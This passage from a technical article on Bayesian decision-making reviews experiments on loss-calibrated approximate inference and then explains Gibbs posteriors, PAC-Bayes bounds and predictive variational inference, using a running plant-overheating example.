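Suppose the operator must report the plant's average daily peak. The exact posterior mean is 1.1 degrees above normal, the approximation is normal with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.2, and the tolerance for excess loss is 0.09. The approximation's estimate is 0.6 too low, which gives an excess loss of 0.36. An acceptable estimate is within 0.3 of the exact mean, so the approximation's mean has to move by 0.3, to 0.8. The repair radius is $0.3^2/(2\times0.04)=1.125$. Moving the mean all the way to 1.1 would raise the radius to 4.5. If the approximation had a standard deviation of 0.4, the same move of 0.3 would need a radius of only 0.28, so by this measure an overconfident approximation needs a larger change to repair.

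If the exact mean were 0.6 instead, the original approximation would already be adequate, and its failure radius would be $(0.3-0.1)^2/(2\times0.04)=0.5$. Any distribution within a divergence of 0.5 from it would also give an acceptable estimate.

These figures assume that the repaired approximation can be any distribution. Restricting it to a particular family can only make the repair harder. For example, normal distributions that treat two parameters as independent cannot represent a correlation between them. If the decision depends only on that correlation, no small change within the family will help. If it also depends on one parameter's variance, changing that variance can compensate for the missing correlation, but in one of Plummer's examples this doubles the KL divergence needed for a small adjustment.

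The best approximating family can also change with the decision, as another of Plummer's examples shows. The exact posterior is a four-dimensional normal with two correlated pairs of parameters, one with a correlation of 0.70 and the other with 0.35. An approximation that keeps only the stronger correlation has a divergence of 0.07 from the posterior, and one that keeps only the weaker has a divergence of 0.62. For a decision that depends on the strongly correlated pair, the first approximation has no excess loss and the second has 0.49. For a decision that depends on the weakly correlated pair, the first has an excess loss of 0.12 and the second has none.

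The framework is better suited to comparing approximations than to producing them, because the repair formula contains $m_P$, and an analyst who knew $m_P$ could report it directly. The framework is most useful on test problems, where a slow but accurate method has supplied the exact posterior, or where the analyst can at least bound the error in the mean. Plummer also takes the posterior as given, so the repair does not correct errors in the likelihood.

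## How much has loss calibration improved decisions?

In most experiments, loss calibration has lowered the decision loss by a few percent or by too little to measure. It helped some neural networks trained on partly wrong labels more, though it is harder to say why. A more accurate approximation that ignored the loss usually did much better than the calibrated methods when researchers tried both.

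### When the model is right by construction

A simulation can isolate approximation error. If researchers fit the same model that generated the data, the likelihood is right, so doing worse than the exact posterior can only result from approximating it badly. The comparison requires the exact posterior, but with 15 data points they can get very close to it by sampling for a long time.

Lacoste-Julien and colleagues ran this kind of test on Gaussian process classification. They generated 100 datasets, each with 15 inputs between 0 and 1, labelled positive or negative. Missing a positive had a loss of 1, and the loss from a false alarm ranged from 1 down to 0.05. They measured each method by $d_L$, the excess loss under the exact posterior, rescaled so that the Bayes action scores 0 and a classifier that always does the opposite scores 1.

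Their baseline was the Laplace approximation, a normal distribution centred on the posterior's peak with the same curvature there. The calibrated algorithm applied the same approximation to the utility-weighted posterior. They also ran ordinary expectation propagation, which ignores the loss. These are the average scores when the test inputs ran from 0.2 to 1.2, so that a fifth of them fell outside the training range:

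| Loss from a false alarm | Laplace | Calibrated Laplace | Expectation propagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.0027 | 0.0035 | 0.0023 |
| 0.63 | 0.0031 | 0.0026 | 0.0024 |
| 0.38 | 0.0088 | 0.0065 | 0.0035 |
| 0.19 | 0.0207 | 0.0196 | 0.0031 |
| 0.05 | 0.1184 | 0.1183 | 0.0024 |

Calibration cut the excess loss by 26% in the third row and raised it by 30% in the first row, where the two mistakes are equally bad. Across all five losses and three ranges of test inputs, it beat the Laplace baseline in 9 of 15 comparisons, tied in 2 and did worse in 4. Expectation propagation had the lowest score in 14 of the 15 comparisons.

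The last row is the most discouraging for loss calibration, which was motivated by rare disasters. In that row, the classifier should call a point positive whenever the probability is above about 5%. The Laplace approximation does badly and calibration hardly changes its score, while expectation propagation does about 49 times better.

Lacoste-Julien and colleagues therefore suggested calibrating expectation propagation itself. Morais and Pillow did so and repeated the experiment with 20 simulated datasets, again of 15 points each. They compared expectation propagation and variational inference, each with and without calibration, for five utility functions and three ranges of test inputs. On the same scale from 0 to 1:

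- Variational inference scored between 0.050 and 0.152. Calibration never improved a score by more than 0.00003.
- Expectation propagation scored between 0.00005 and 0.00137. Calibration improved 6 of the 15 scores, left 1 unchanged and worsened 8, including all three for the most lopsided utility.

No method differed from its loss-calibrated version by a statistically significant amount. The excess losses for expectation propagation, however, were 60 to 1,800 times smaller than those for the other family of methods.

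All four approximations were normal distributions. Loss calibration assumes that no member of the family is close enough to the posterior, so the search has to give up accuracy somewhere and should do so where it won't hurt the decision. In this experiment, a normal distribution led to almost perfect decisions, but the variational search didn't find it with or without the utility term, so the problem was the search rather than the restriction to normal distributions.

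This may not carry over to larger models. Lacoste-Julien and colleagues note that expectation propagation was already known to work especially well for Gaussian process classification, and Vadera and colleagues point out that methods based on expectation propagation give biased estimates for the complicated posteriors of neural networks.

Vadera and colleagues ran a small simulation with neural networks. They drew 90 points from one cloud and 10 from another, trained a network with 50 hidden units, and set the cost of missing a member of the smaller class at 1 and the cost of a false alarm at 0.1. They then applied their correction, the second network trained on the predictions, to three approximations and repeated everything ten times:

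| Approximation | Average cost without correction | Average cost with correction |
|---|---|---|
| Variational inference | 0.019 | 0.016 |
| Sampling | 0.018 | 0.017 |
| Laplace | 0.021 | 0.018 |

Each test set had 100 points, so one false alarm added 0.001 to the average cost and one missed positive added 0.01. The corrections saved the equivalent of one to three false alarms per test set. The average cost varied much more between repetitions, with standard deviations of 0.007 to 0.011. Sampling isn't restricted to a simple family of distributions, yet without the correction its average cost was only 0.001 lower than that of variational inference. As Vadera and colleagues say, the approximations were probably already good, which left little for any method to improve.

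### Wrong labels and the weighted baseline

The largest gains come from networks trained on data with wrong labels. Cobb and colleagues simulated blood tests for 150 patients who were healthy, moderately ill or severely ill, then mislabeled 30% of the healthy patients and 42% of the ill ones in the training data. They compared three dropout networks, one trained with the standard objective, one with a weighted objective that counted the labels "moderate" and "severe" twice, and one with their utility penalty. All three then assigned the diagnosis with the highest expected utility.

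No network called an ill patient healthy. They differed mostly in how they treated healthy patients:

| Network | Healthy patients diagnosed healthy | Diagnosed moderate | Diagnosed severe | Average cost per patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76% | 18% | 6% | £3.50 |
| Weighted | 15% | 67% | 18% | £12.07 |
| Loss-calibrated | 90% | 8% | 2% | £1.82 |

The last column applies their costs to their full set of error rates, assuming the three groups are equally large. The calibrated network has roughly half the cost of the standard one, although it does slightly worse on the severely ill, classifying 3% of them as moderate.

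Cobb and colleagues attribute the weighted network's failure to overfitting to the wrong labels, but much of it follows from the weighting itself. In the training data, healthy patients were labelled "healthy" 70% of the time, "moderate" 16% and "severe" 14%. A network that learned those frequencies exactly would give an expected utility of 1.56 for diagnosing healthy and 1.34 for moderate, so it would make the right diagnosis. Doubling the weight of the two illnesses changes the learned frequencies to about 54%, 25% and 22%. The expected utilities are then 1.32 for healthy and 1.42 for moderate, so the network would wrongly diagnose moderate illness.

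The costs affect the weighted network's diagnosis twice, first through the training weights and then through the decision rule. Assigning the most probable label, which is still "healthy", would have avoided this mistake. The experiment is good evidence against combining class weights with a utility-based decision rule, and weaker evidence that calibration is better than weighting.

Their next experiment tested whether calibration helps a network that is too small to learn everything. They trained networks with a single hidden layer of 20 to 100 units on 2,500 handwritten digits and tested them on 10,000. The digits 3 and 8 had priority, so a wrong answer of 3 or 8 had a utility of 0.3, any other wrong answer 0 and a correct answer 1. With clean labels, the standard, weighted and calibrated networks all achieved similar utilities. With half the training labels reassigned at random, the calibrated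 network did best and the weighted network did worst. The gaps shrank when fewer labels were wrong, so the advantage seems to come from label noise, not from small network size alone.

Vadera and colleagues found a similar pattern after randomizing between 30% and 70% of the labels in two image datasets. At the lower noise levels, their correction was only slightly better than the uncorrected predictions and about as good as calibrated sampling. At moderate levels it beat every alternative, and at the highest levels all the methods did badly.

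All these networks were trained on corrupted labels and tested on clean ones. Even an exact posterior would predict the corrupted labels, so a better approximation of the posterior can't explain the gains. A more likely explanation, at least for the networks of Cobb and colleagues, is that the utility penalty can pull a prediction away from the recorded label, which helps if that label is wrong. This property is useful, but it has little to do with the decision theory that motivated the penalty.

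### Road scenes and music

Real data provide a harder test because nobody knows the true process. Cobb and colleagues trained a network with about 5.5 million parameters to label every pixel of images taken from a moving car, using 367 images for training and 233 for testing. Their utility function favoured cars, pedestrians and cyclists over sky and buildings, and a correct label earned 0.8. They measured the average utility twice, once for the most probable label and once for the label with the highest expected utility:

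| Network | Utility, most probable label | Utility, best expected utility | Overlap for cars | Overlap for pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.619 | 0.676 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Weighted | 0.633 | 0.682 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| Loss-calibrated | 0.652 | 0.685 | 0.39 | 0.13 |

Most of the gain came from the decision rule. Having the standard network choose the label with the highest expected utility, instead of the most probable label, raised its utility by 0.057 without any change to training. Loss calibration added another 0.009, or about 1.3%, and the calibrated network scored only 0.003 higher than the weighted network. The tables don't show how much results vary between training runs, so it's hard to know whether the calibrated network would still lead in a second run.

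The results in the last two columns look better for calibration. Overlap is the number of pixels that the network correctly assigns to a class, divided by the number that either the network or the true labelling assigns to it. Calibration raised overlap by more than a third for cars and doubled it for pedestrians, though from a very low base, and left it about the same for roads, pavements and trees. Vadera and colleagues also report higher overlap for cars, pedestrians and cyclists on the same images, using their correction and a different table of losses.

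Kuśmierczyk and colleagues tested loss calibration on continuous decisions, starting with the eight-schools model, a standard textbook problem in which eight noisy estimates of a treatment's effect share a common prior. Their loss function penalized an overestimate four times as heavily as an underestimate of the same size. Calibration reduced the loss by about 1% and moved the approximation towards a region where the exact posterior has more probability. But they measured the loss on the same eight observations they had used to fit the model, so the 1% reduction is weak evidence that calibration would improve new decisions.

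Their larger experiment did use held-out data. They recorded how many times each of 1,000 users of the music service Last.fm had played each of 100 popular artists, on a log scale. The model explains these counts with 20 hidden factors, which describe users' tastes and artists' styles. They fitted it to a random half of the entries and predicted the rest. Calibration lowered the loss by 1–4% compared with ordinary variational inference, both for squared error and for three losses that weighted overestimates and underestimates in different proportions. In this test, calibration took about ten times as long to run.

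A gain on held-out data is real whatever caused it, but it doesn't show which fault the method repaired, because held-out loss reflects both a poor approximation and a wrong likelihood. The likelihood was probably quite wrong here. Kuśmierczyk and colleagues fixed the model's noise parameter at 10 instead of estimating it. If that is a standard deviation, the model spreads log counts over a range of about 40, but a user would need to play one artist about 22,000 times to reach a log count of 10. If it is a variance, the range is still about 13.

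This matters for the interpretation because calibration tends to reduce spread. Under squared error, the expected loss of the best prediction is the predictive variance, so the utility term rewards approximations with less of it. Less variance could improve the predictions of a model with too much noise without bringing the approximation closer to the exact posterior.

Researchers could help separate the two explanations by sampling from the same model for a long time and computing the held-out loss of the resulting decisions, which would be close to the loss of the exact posterior. If calibration brings the loss down towards that level, it is probably correcting the approximation, but if the loss falls below it, calibration must be compensating for an error in the model. This test is easy for eight schools but takes a lot of computation for a large neural network, where calibration would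 be most useful.

Vadera and colleagues rotated photographs by up to 30 degrees and let the system either classify each one or refer it to an expert. A wrong label had a loss of 1, and the loss for a referral varied. Their corrected predictions had a lower average loss and a higher accuracy than plain sampling and calibrated sampling at every referral loss tested. But they trained the correcting network on ten rotated copies of each image and on the predictions of 30 sampled networks, and some of the improvement may come from this extra training. A control network trained in the same way, but without the decision loss, would show how much of the gain comes from that loss.

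### Calibration or a better approximation?

The benefit of loss calibration has to be compared with that of other uses of the same computing time. An analyst who has time for a method that takes ten times as long could instead use a richer approximating family, sample for longer or fit a better model. Each alternative also produces a posterior that the analyst can reuse for another loss.

The Gaussian process experiments suggest that improving the approximation should come first. They don't show what a richer family would add, because expectation propagation was also restricted to normal distributions and did better by fitting them more accurately. Kuśmierczyk and colleagues regard richer families as complementary to calibration, since an analyst can calibrate within any family, but their experiments only use approximations that treat all the parameters as independent. A useful experiment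 would compare a calibrated simple family with an uncalibrated rich one on the same decision, using the same amount of computation.

In principle, the gain from calibration must shrink as the approximation improves, and a perfect approximation leaves nothing to correct. Calibration can even make decisions worse at that point, because computing expected utilities under the utility-weighted posterior instead of the posterior itself counts the utility twice. Vadera and colleagues' calibrated sampler draws from a utility-weighted posterior, so it may be a weaker comparison for their correction than it appears.

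Loss calibration looks most promising when the posterior is too complicated for any computationally feasible method to approximate well, the loss is asymmetric, and the same decision will be made many times. Road-scene labelling meets these conditions, and loss calibration raised utility there by about 1.3%.

### Learning the action directly

Vadera and colleagues' correction is *amortized*, meaning that it does the heavy computation once, during training, so that each later decision needs little. On the road scenes, it runs one network per image, while the calibrated sampler runs all 30 of its sampled networks. Its training time also grew more slowly than the sampler's as the number of cost functions increased. The decision-making model in *Correcting Predictions for Approximate Bayesian Inference* also takes a single pass once trained, but Vadera and colleagues consider it hard to apply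 to large neural networks because it was designed for posteriors with few dimensions.

It is also possible to skip the posterior altogether. The analyst draws a parameter from the prior, simulates a dataset from the likelihood, and trains a network $a_\phi$, with weights $\phi$, to turn the dataset into an action with a low loss:

$$\min_{\phi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\pi,\;D\sim p(D\mid\theta)}\big[L(\theta,a_\phi(D))\big].$$

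For any dataset, the action that minimizes this average is the Bayes action under the exact posterior. A network flexible enough and trained for long enough would therefore learn $a_{\text{post}}$ without anyone computing a posterior. For the plant operator with four readings, it would learn to keep the plant running if the readings average less than about 0.06 and to shut it down otherwise.

Training a network on simulations to choose actions directly removes the approximate posterior as a source of error, but the network can still choose badly, especially for datasets that were rare in the simulations. It also needs retraining if the loss changes, unless the loss is one of its inputs.

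It does not protect against a wrong likelihood. In the plant example with the misspecified model, the network would learn the same rule as the exact posterior, so it would also leave the plant running after a hundred readings. It might also behave unpredictably, because its training data would not have included readings as spread out as the real ones.

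## How does a Gibbs posterior replace the likelihood with a loss?

Loss calibration keeps the likelihood, including its errors. A *Gibbs posterior*, also called a generalized Bayes posterior, replaces the likelihood in Bayes' rule with a loss on the recorded data. Parameter values gain weight if they have a low loss on those data, whether or not they make the data probable.

### An update without a likelihood

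Let $\ell(\theta,x)$ be the loss of the parameter value $\theta$ on the observation $x$. The Gibbs posterior adds up this loss over the data and reweights the prior:

$$q(\theta)=\frac{\pi(\theta)\,e^{-\eta L_n(\theta)}}{Z},\qquad L_n(\theta)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta,x_i),\qquad Z=\int\pi(\theta)\,e^{-\eta L_n(\theta)}\,d\theta .$$

The *learning rate* $\eta > 0$ sets the weight of the data relative to the prior. A value near zero leaves the prior almost unchanged, and a very large value puts nearly all the probability on the parameters with the lowest loss.

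Here $\theta$ can be anything that a loss can score. *A general framework for updating belief distributions* (Bissiri, Holmes and Walker, 2016) gives the example of a median, which is the $\theta$ that minimizes the expected value of $|\theta-x|$. A similar loss, the check loss, can pick out any other percentile. The plant operator could use it to learn the 98th percentile of daily peaks, by penalizing underestimates 49 times as heavily as overestimates. If that percentile is above 2.5, the probability of overheating is above 2% and the operator should shut down. This method needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution of peaks.

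For a worked update, suppose that the operator considers only three values for the average peak: 0, 1 and 2. The model with a standard deviation of 1 gives a 0.6% chance of overheating if the average is 0, so that value recommends running the plant. The chances for 1 and 2 are 6.7% and 30.9%, so those values recommend shutting down. Let the loss of each value be the decision loss of the action it recommends. The last ten peaks were −3.0, −2.2, −1.5, −1.0, −0.4, 0.2, 0.8, 1.5, 2.2 and 3.4, so the plant overheated once. With $\eta=0.05$:

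| Average peak | Prior | Action | Loss over ten days | $e^{-0.05L_n}$ | Prior × factor | Gibbs posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | run | 50 | 0.082 | 0.021 | 4.3% |
| 1 | 50% | shut down | 10 | 0.607 | 0.303 | 63.8% |
| 2 | 25% | shut down | 10 | 0.607 | 0.152 | 31.9% |

The products add up to $Z=0.475$, and dividing each by $Z$ gives the last column. The update moves weight away from running, the action that would have had the higher loss. A Gibbs posterior keeps the prior ratio between any parameter values with the same loss, so the averages of 1 and 2, which both lead to the same action, stay at two to one.

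Ordinary Bayes is the case where the loss is the *log loss*, $\ell(\theta,x)=-\log p(x\mid\theta)$, and $\eta=1$. Then $e^{-L_n(\theta)}$ is the likelihood and $Z$ is the evidence. With the same prior and readings, ordinary Bayes gives 98.7% posterior probability to an average peak of 0, and the operator runs the plant.

### Expected loss plus a penalty

The Gibbs posterior is also the solution to an optimization problem. Among all distributions $q$, it minimizes the expected loss plus a penalty for moving away from the prior:

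$$q^{*}=\arg\min_{q}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_q[L_n(\theta)]+\frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi)\Big\}.$$

To see this, take logarithms in the definition of the Gibbs posterior $q^{*}$ and solve for the loss, which gives $L_n(\theta)=\frac1\eta\big(\log\pi(\theta)-\log q^{*}(\theta)-\log Z\big)$. Substituting this into the expression in braces cancels the prior:

$$\mathbb{E}_q[L_n(\theta)]+\frac1\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi)=\frac1\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q^{*})-\frac1\eta\log Z .$$

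Only the first term on the right depends on $q$, and it is zero when $q=q^{*}$ and positive otherwise.

In the plant example, the prior has an expected loss of 20 and no penalty. Putting all the weight on an average of 1 lowers the expected loss to 10 but adds a penalty of 13.9. The Gibbs posterior has an expected loss of 11.7 and a penalty of 3.1, for a total of 14.9.

With the log loss and $\eta=1$, minimizing the quantity in braces is the same as maximizing the evidence lower bound. An analyst who cannot compute a Gibbs posterior can therefore use variational inference, which reintroduces approximation error.

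### The argument from coherence

The formula above makes the exponential look like one choice among many, but Bissiri and colleagues argue that it is the only sensible one. They define the parameter as the value that would minimize the expected loss under the true, unknown process. An analyst can have prior beliefs about that value, and data are informative about it, so there must be some rule that turns a prior and a loss into a posterior. They require the rule to meet five conditions:

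1. Updating on one observation and then on another gives the same result as updating once on the sum of their losses.
2. Ruling out some parameter values before the update gives the same result as ruling them out afterwards.
3. Raising the loss of some values, and leaving the others alone, lowers the probability of those values.
4. A loss that is the same for every value leaves the prior unchanged.
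5. Adding a constant to the loss of every value makes no difference.

They prove that only the exponential rule meets all five conditions when the parameter has three possible values. They say that the proof extends easily to countably many values, but that a general parameter space would need more work.

The conditions require the rule to be exponential. By the second and fifth conditions, the new odds between two values depend only on their old odds and the difference between their losses. Suppose that $A$ and $B$ have the same loss, and let $C$ be a third value. The odds between $A$ and $B$ do not change, so the data must multiply the odds of $A$ against $C$ and of $B$ against $C$ by the same factor. This holds whatever the prior odds were, so the factor depends only on the difference in loss, $d$. By the first condition, the factor for a sum of two differences is the product of their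 separate factors. The only decreasing functions with this property are exponentials, $e^{-\eta d}$.

Other rules fail these conditions. For example, dividing the prior by $1+L_n$ also favours low losses, but two successive losses of 1 would divide a parameter value's weight by 4, while a single loss of 2 would divide it by 3. The conditions do not determine $\eta$, since any positive value meets them.

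Bissiri and colleagues use the method to study the survival of 918 colon cancer patients. Their loss depends only on the order in which patients died, which is enough to learn about the effects of genes. A full Bayesian analysis would also need a model of the underlying death rate over time, which is of no interest here and could be wrong.

The argument assumes that losses add up across observations. *Valid belief updates for prequentially additive loss functions arising in Semi-Modular Inference* (2022) considers losses that depend on the current prior, so their sum is ambiguous until the prior in each term is specified. It replaces ordinary addition with a sum over batches of data, where each batch's loss is computed using the prior updated on the earlier batches. The paper acknowledges that this seems circular, because defining the loss already requires an update rule.

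### A bound on future loss

PAC-Bayes theory offers another justification, which makes no claim about beliefs. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", and the theory bounds the loss of a distribution over parameters on new data. Let $R_n(\theta)=L_n(\theta)/n$ be the average past loss and $R(\theta)$ the expected loss on a new observation. The minimum in the previous derivation implies that, for any function $f$, $\mathbb{E}_q[f]\le\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi)+\log\mathbb{E}_\pi[e^{f}]$. Setting $f=\eta n(R-R_n)$ gives

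$$\mathbb{E}_q[R(\theta)]\le\mathbb{E}_q[R_n(\theta)]+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi)}{\eta n}+\frac{1}{\eta n}\log\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[e^{\eta n(R(\theta)-R_n(\theta))}\big].$$

The last term is the same for every $q$, so the Gibbs posterior, which minimizes the other terms, minimizes the whole bound. For independent observations, losses between 0 and 1, and a prior fixed before seeing the data, the last term is at most $\eta/8+\log(1/\delta)/(\eta n)$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. These results hold even if the model is wrong and nobody believes the prior.

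The guarantee can be weak, however. Wang and Yang (2026), in *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory*, quote an early bound by McAllester, in which the allowance for bad luck is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi)+\log(1/\delta)+\tfrac52\log n+8}{2n-1}} .$$

Dividing the losses by 50 puts them between 0 and 1. With a thousand readings from the plant, 95% confidence and the worked example's KL divergence of 0.16, the allowance is then 0.12, or 6 in the original units. The true difference between running the plant and shutting it down is 4.3, so even a thousand readings would not be enough to distinguish the two using this bound. Wang and Yang also discuss faster bounds, which shrink in proportion to $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$. These require the variance of a parameter's extra loss over the best parameter to be at most proportional to the mean of that extra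 loss.

Bissiri and colleagues see the two arguments as complementary. They point out that minimizing an upper bound on future loss doesn't by itself justify using the result as a belief, and that PAC-Bayes theory does not address whether successive posteriors are coherent with one another.

### Which loss?

The loss in a Gibbs posterior can measure different things, even for the same data and the same decision. Write $a_\theta$ for the Bayes action under the forecast $p(x\mid\theta)$, and $S$ for a scoring rule, where lower scores are better. Three natural choices are:

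- the decision loss of the action that each parameter value recommends, $\mathbb{E}_q[L(x,a_\theta)]$;
- a score for each value's own forecast, $\mathbb{E}_q[S(p(\cdot\mid\theta),x)]$;
- a score for the averaged forecast, $S\big(\mathbb{E}_q[p(\cdot\mid\theta)],x\big)$.

The plant example used the decision loss of each recommended action. If the operator scores each forecast separately, the answer depends on which part of the forecast they score. The next table adds two versions of the log score, both with $\eta=1$. One scores the forecast of the day's peak, which gives ordinary Bayes, and the other scores only the forecast of whether the plant will overheat.

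| Average peak | Posterior from decision loss | Log score for the peak | Posterior | Log score for overheating | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.3% | 27.5 | 98.7% | 5.1 | 6.6% |
| 1 | 63.8% | 32.5 | 1.3% | 3.3 | 80.8% |
| 2 | 31.9% | 47.5 | 0.0% | 4.5 | 12.6% |

The peaks average zero, so scoring the whole forecast favours an average of 0. That value gives overheating only a 0.6% chance, although it happened on one day in ten. Scoring the overheating forecast instead favours an average of 1. Averaged over the resulting posterior, the chance of overheating is 9.3%, close to the true 10.6%, so the operator shuts down. Focused Bayesian prediction develops the same idea of scoring only the part of a forecast that matters.

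The decision loss is closest to what the operator cares about, but it treats a 6.7% chance of overheating the same as a 31% chance. A score can distinguish them, and the posterior it gives is easier to reuse for a different decision. But a score can use the model's limited flexibility to fit features that don't matter to the decision, as the log score for the peak does here.

### Scoring the averaged forecast

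An operator who plans to act on the averaged forecast may want to score that forecast directly. No Gibbs posterior does this, because it uses an expected loss under $q$, which is linear in $q$: mixing two distributions half and half gives the average of their expected losses. The score of an averaged forecast is not linear in $q$. Suppose one parameter value gives a 10% chance of overheating, another gives 90%, and the plant overheats. Their log scores are 2.30 and 0.11, which average 1.20, but the averaged forecast of 50% has a log score of 0.69.

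Minimizing the log score of the averaged forecast plus the usual penalty leads to the condition

$$q(\theta)\;\propto\;\pi(\theta)\exp\Big\{\eta\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p(x_i\mid\theta)}{\int p(x_i\mid\theta')\,q(\theta')\,d\theta'}\Big\}.$$

This resembles a Gibbs posterior, but $q$ appears on both sides of the equation. A parameter value gains more weight for predicting an observation well if the rest of the distribution predicts it badly, so its weight also depends on how well the other values predict.

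Morningstar, Alemi and Dillon (2020) show in *PAC^m-Bayes* that the ordinary posterior minimizes a bound on the average log loss of individual forecasts. By Jensen's inequality, that average is never lower than the log loss of the averaged forecast, so the bound also applies to the averaged forecast's log loss. There, the bound is tight if the model is right but can be very loose if the model is wrong.

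Their alternative draws $m$ parameter values at a time and scores the average of their forecasts:

$$-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}_{\theta_1,\dots,\theta_m\sim q}\Big[\log\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}p(x_i\mid\theta_j)\Big]+\frac{1}{\eta n}\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi).$$

When $m=1$, this is the standard objective. As $m$ grows, the first term approaches the score of the fully averaged forecast. Morningstar and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the objective plus a term that does not depend on $q$ is an upper bound on future log loss. That extra term can grow with $m$, so a larger $m$ doesn't always help. The change can take one line of code in an existing variational inference program.

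They illustrate it by fitting a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 to five observations from a mixture of two much wider normals. The KL divergence from the truth to the ordinary posterior predictive was 9.6 bits, and with infinite data it would have been 10.0. Scoring the averaged forecast reduced the divergence to 0.38 bits. In three regression tasks with deliberately wrong noise assumptions and 10,000 training points each, it fell from 46.2 to 0.2, from 20.3 to 0.03 and from 14.2 to 0.15. These are favourable cases, because an average of the model's forecasts could come close to the truth in each. Averaging can only widen a normal forecast, so it would not help a model whose noise was already too large.

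Lai, Linero and Yao (2026), in *Predictive variational inference*, extend the approach to scoring rules in general. They search a flexible family for the $q$ whose averaged forecast has the best total score on the data, with an optional penalty for distance from either the prior or the ordinary posterior. One version, which uses the log score and the prior penalty, is the same as Morningstar and colleagues' method. Others use scores that need only simulated outcomes, so they work for models whose likelihood can't be computed.

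One of their test cases matches the misspecified plant, where the ordinary posterior shrinks to a point at 0. Their posterior instead converges to a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 3 as data accumulates. Adding the model's own variance of 1 gives a forecast variance of 4, which is the true variance. In the plant, this forecast gives a 10.6% chance of overheating, so the operator shuts down.

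In this case $q$ no longer describes uncertainty about a fixed parameter, because after a million readings the operator would know the average peak almost exactly, but $q$ would still have a standard deviation of 1.7. Lai and colleagues interpret $q$ as describing how a parameter varies across a population. In a test on simulated microscope images of a protein that opens to different degrees, their method recovered the distribution of shapes, while the ordinary posterior collapsed to a single shape. But this interpretation needs evidence beyond the readings themselves. The plant's average might vary from day to day, or the noise around a constant average might be larger than the model assumes. Both would produce the same distribution of peaks, so the operator could not distinguish them with any number of independent readings.

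A distribution that stays wide can also be a sign that the model is wrong. Lai and colleagues fitted a model of voter turnout in which income had the same effect in every US state. Their posterior was wider for Alaska and Kentucky than for other states, which suggested letting the effect vary, and the larger model then estimated different slopes for those two states. However, when the model is right, the method's posterior narrows more slowly than the ordinary one. The optimization is also harder, the best $q$ may not be unique, and the method assumes that observations are independent given any covariates.

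### When is the result a belief?

Bissiri and colleagues describe a Gibbs posterior as a valid representation of the analyst's beliefs. McAlinn and Takanashi (2026), in *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?*, argue that this is usually wrong. They distinguish a *belief posterior*, which is a probability distribution obtained by conditioning a joint model on data, from a *decision posterior*, which is a rule for choosing a parameter or action at random. Their theorem is that a Gibbs posterior matches an ordinary Bayesian posterior for all possible data if and only if there are a likelihood $p_\theta(x)$ and a function $c(x)$ such that

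$$\ell(\theta,x)=-\frac1\eta\log p_\theta(x)+c(x).$$

The loss has to be a negative log-likelihood, up to scale and a term that depends only on the data. That term cancels when the posterior is normalized.

Some losses fail this test. McAlinn and Takanashi consider the loss $x^2/(2\sigma^2)$ for an unknown spread $\sigma$, which is the log loss of a normal distribution without the $\log\sigma$ term. Increasing $\sigma$ lowers this loss for every nonzero observation, so a matching likelihood would have to increase with $\sigma$ at all of them. That is impossible because the density for each $\sigma$ must integrate to 1.

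Other losses also pass, including some that look unrelated to any likelihood. For example, the absolute error $|\theta-x|$ is the log loss of a Laplace distribution. McAlinn and Takanashi show that the result is a belief posterior if the integral of $e^{-\eta\ell(\theta,x)}$ over $x$ is finite and the same for every $\theta$. They also present this check as necessary, but adding a term to the loss that depends only on the data can change the integral without changing the posterior, so a loss that fails the check may still satisfy the theorem.

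The plant's decision loss does this. The integral is infinite for an average peak of 0, since running the plant has no loss on any cool day. Yet with $\eta=0.05$, the update in the worked example is what ordinary Bayes would give if the chance of overheating were 0.46% for an average of 0 and 5.3% for averages of 1 and 2. With $\eta=0.1$, those chances would be 0.07% and 9.6%. The operator's own model gives 0.6%, 6.7% and 30.9% for averages of 0, 1 and 2. So some likelihood does make the update Bayesian, but the operator doesn't believe it, and it changes with $\eta$, which has nothing to do with the plant. The theorem is therefore more useful for ruling out beliefs than for establishing them.

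For losses that fail, McAlinn and Takanashi justify the Gibbs posterior differently. They assume that the analyst ranks random rules by expected loss plus a penalty for departing from a default rule, which serves as the prior. They also require that unrelated problems can be solved separately. If an operator handles two independent plants, for example, the best rule for the pair should be the best rule for each plant, applied independently. Within a broad class of penalties, only KL divergence meets this requirement, and it leads to the Gibbs formula. When the problems are linked, as in a time series or a ranking, the requirement is unreasonable and the argument gives no reason to prefer KL divergence.

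The penalty is essential because, under the standard axioms of expected utility, minimizing expected loss alone would put all the weight on the best action. If we used the Gibbs posterior in the plant example to choose actions at random, it would run the plant with probability 4.3%. Its expected loss over the ten recorded days would be 11.7, compared with a loss of 10 for always shutting down. A spread-out Gibbs posterior therefore has to be justified by a preference for staying near the default, or by a reason to distrust the recorded losses, such as the small sample that PAC-Bayes bounds account for.

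Sometimes the object of inference is clearly a rule from the start. *A Generalized-Bayes Perspective on Counterfactual Explanations* (Kinjo, 2026) considers a person whom a model has refused insurance and who wants to know which changes, such as a change in income or occupation, would lead to approval. The Gibbs posterior is a distribution over possible changes. Its loss penalizes changes that fail to get approval, and its prior favours small changes. Kinjo then uses a separate decision loss to pick one change from this distribution, and warns that the mean may fall between two changes that would get approval but not get approval itself.

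### Bayes factors and the learning rate

The distinction matters most when analysts compare models. They usually use the *Bayes factor*, the ratio of one model's evidence to another's, and the natural substitute for evidence in a Gibbs posterior is $Z$. McAlinn and Takanashi show that the posterior does not determine $Z$, because adding $c(x)$ to the loss leaves the posterior unchanged but multiplies $Z$ by $e^{-\eta c(x)}$.

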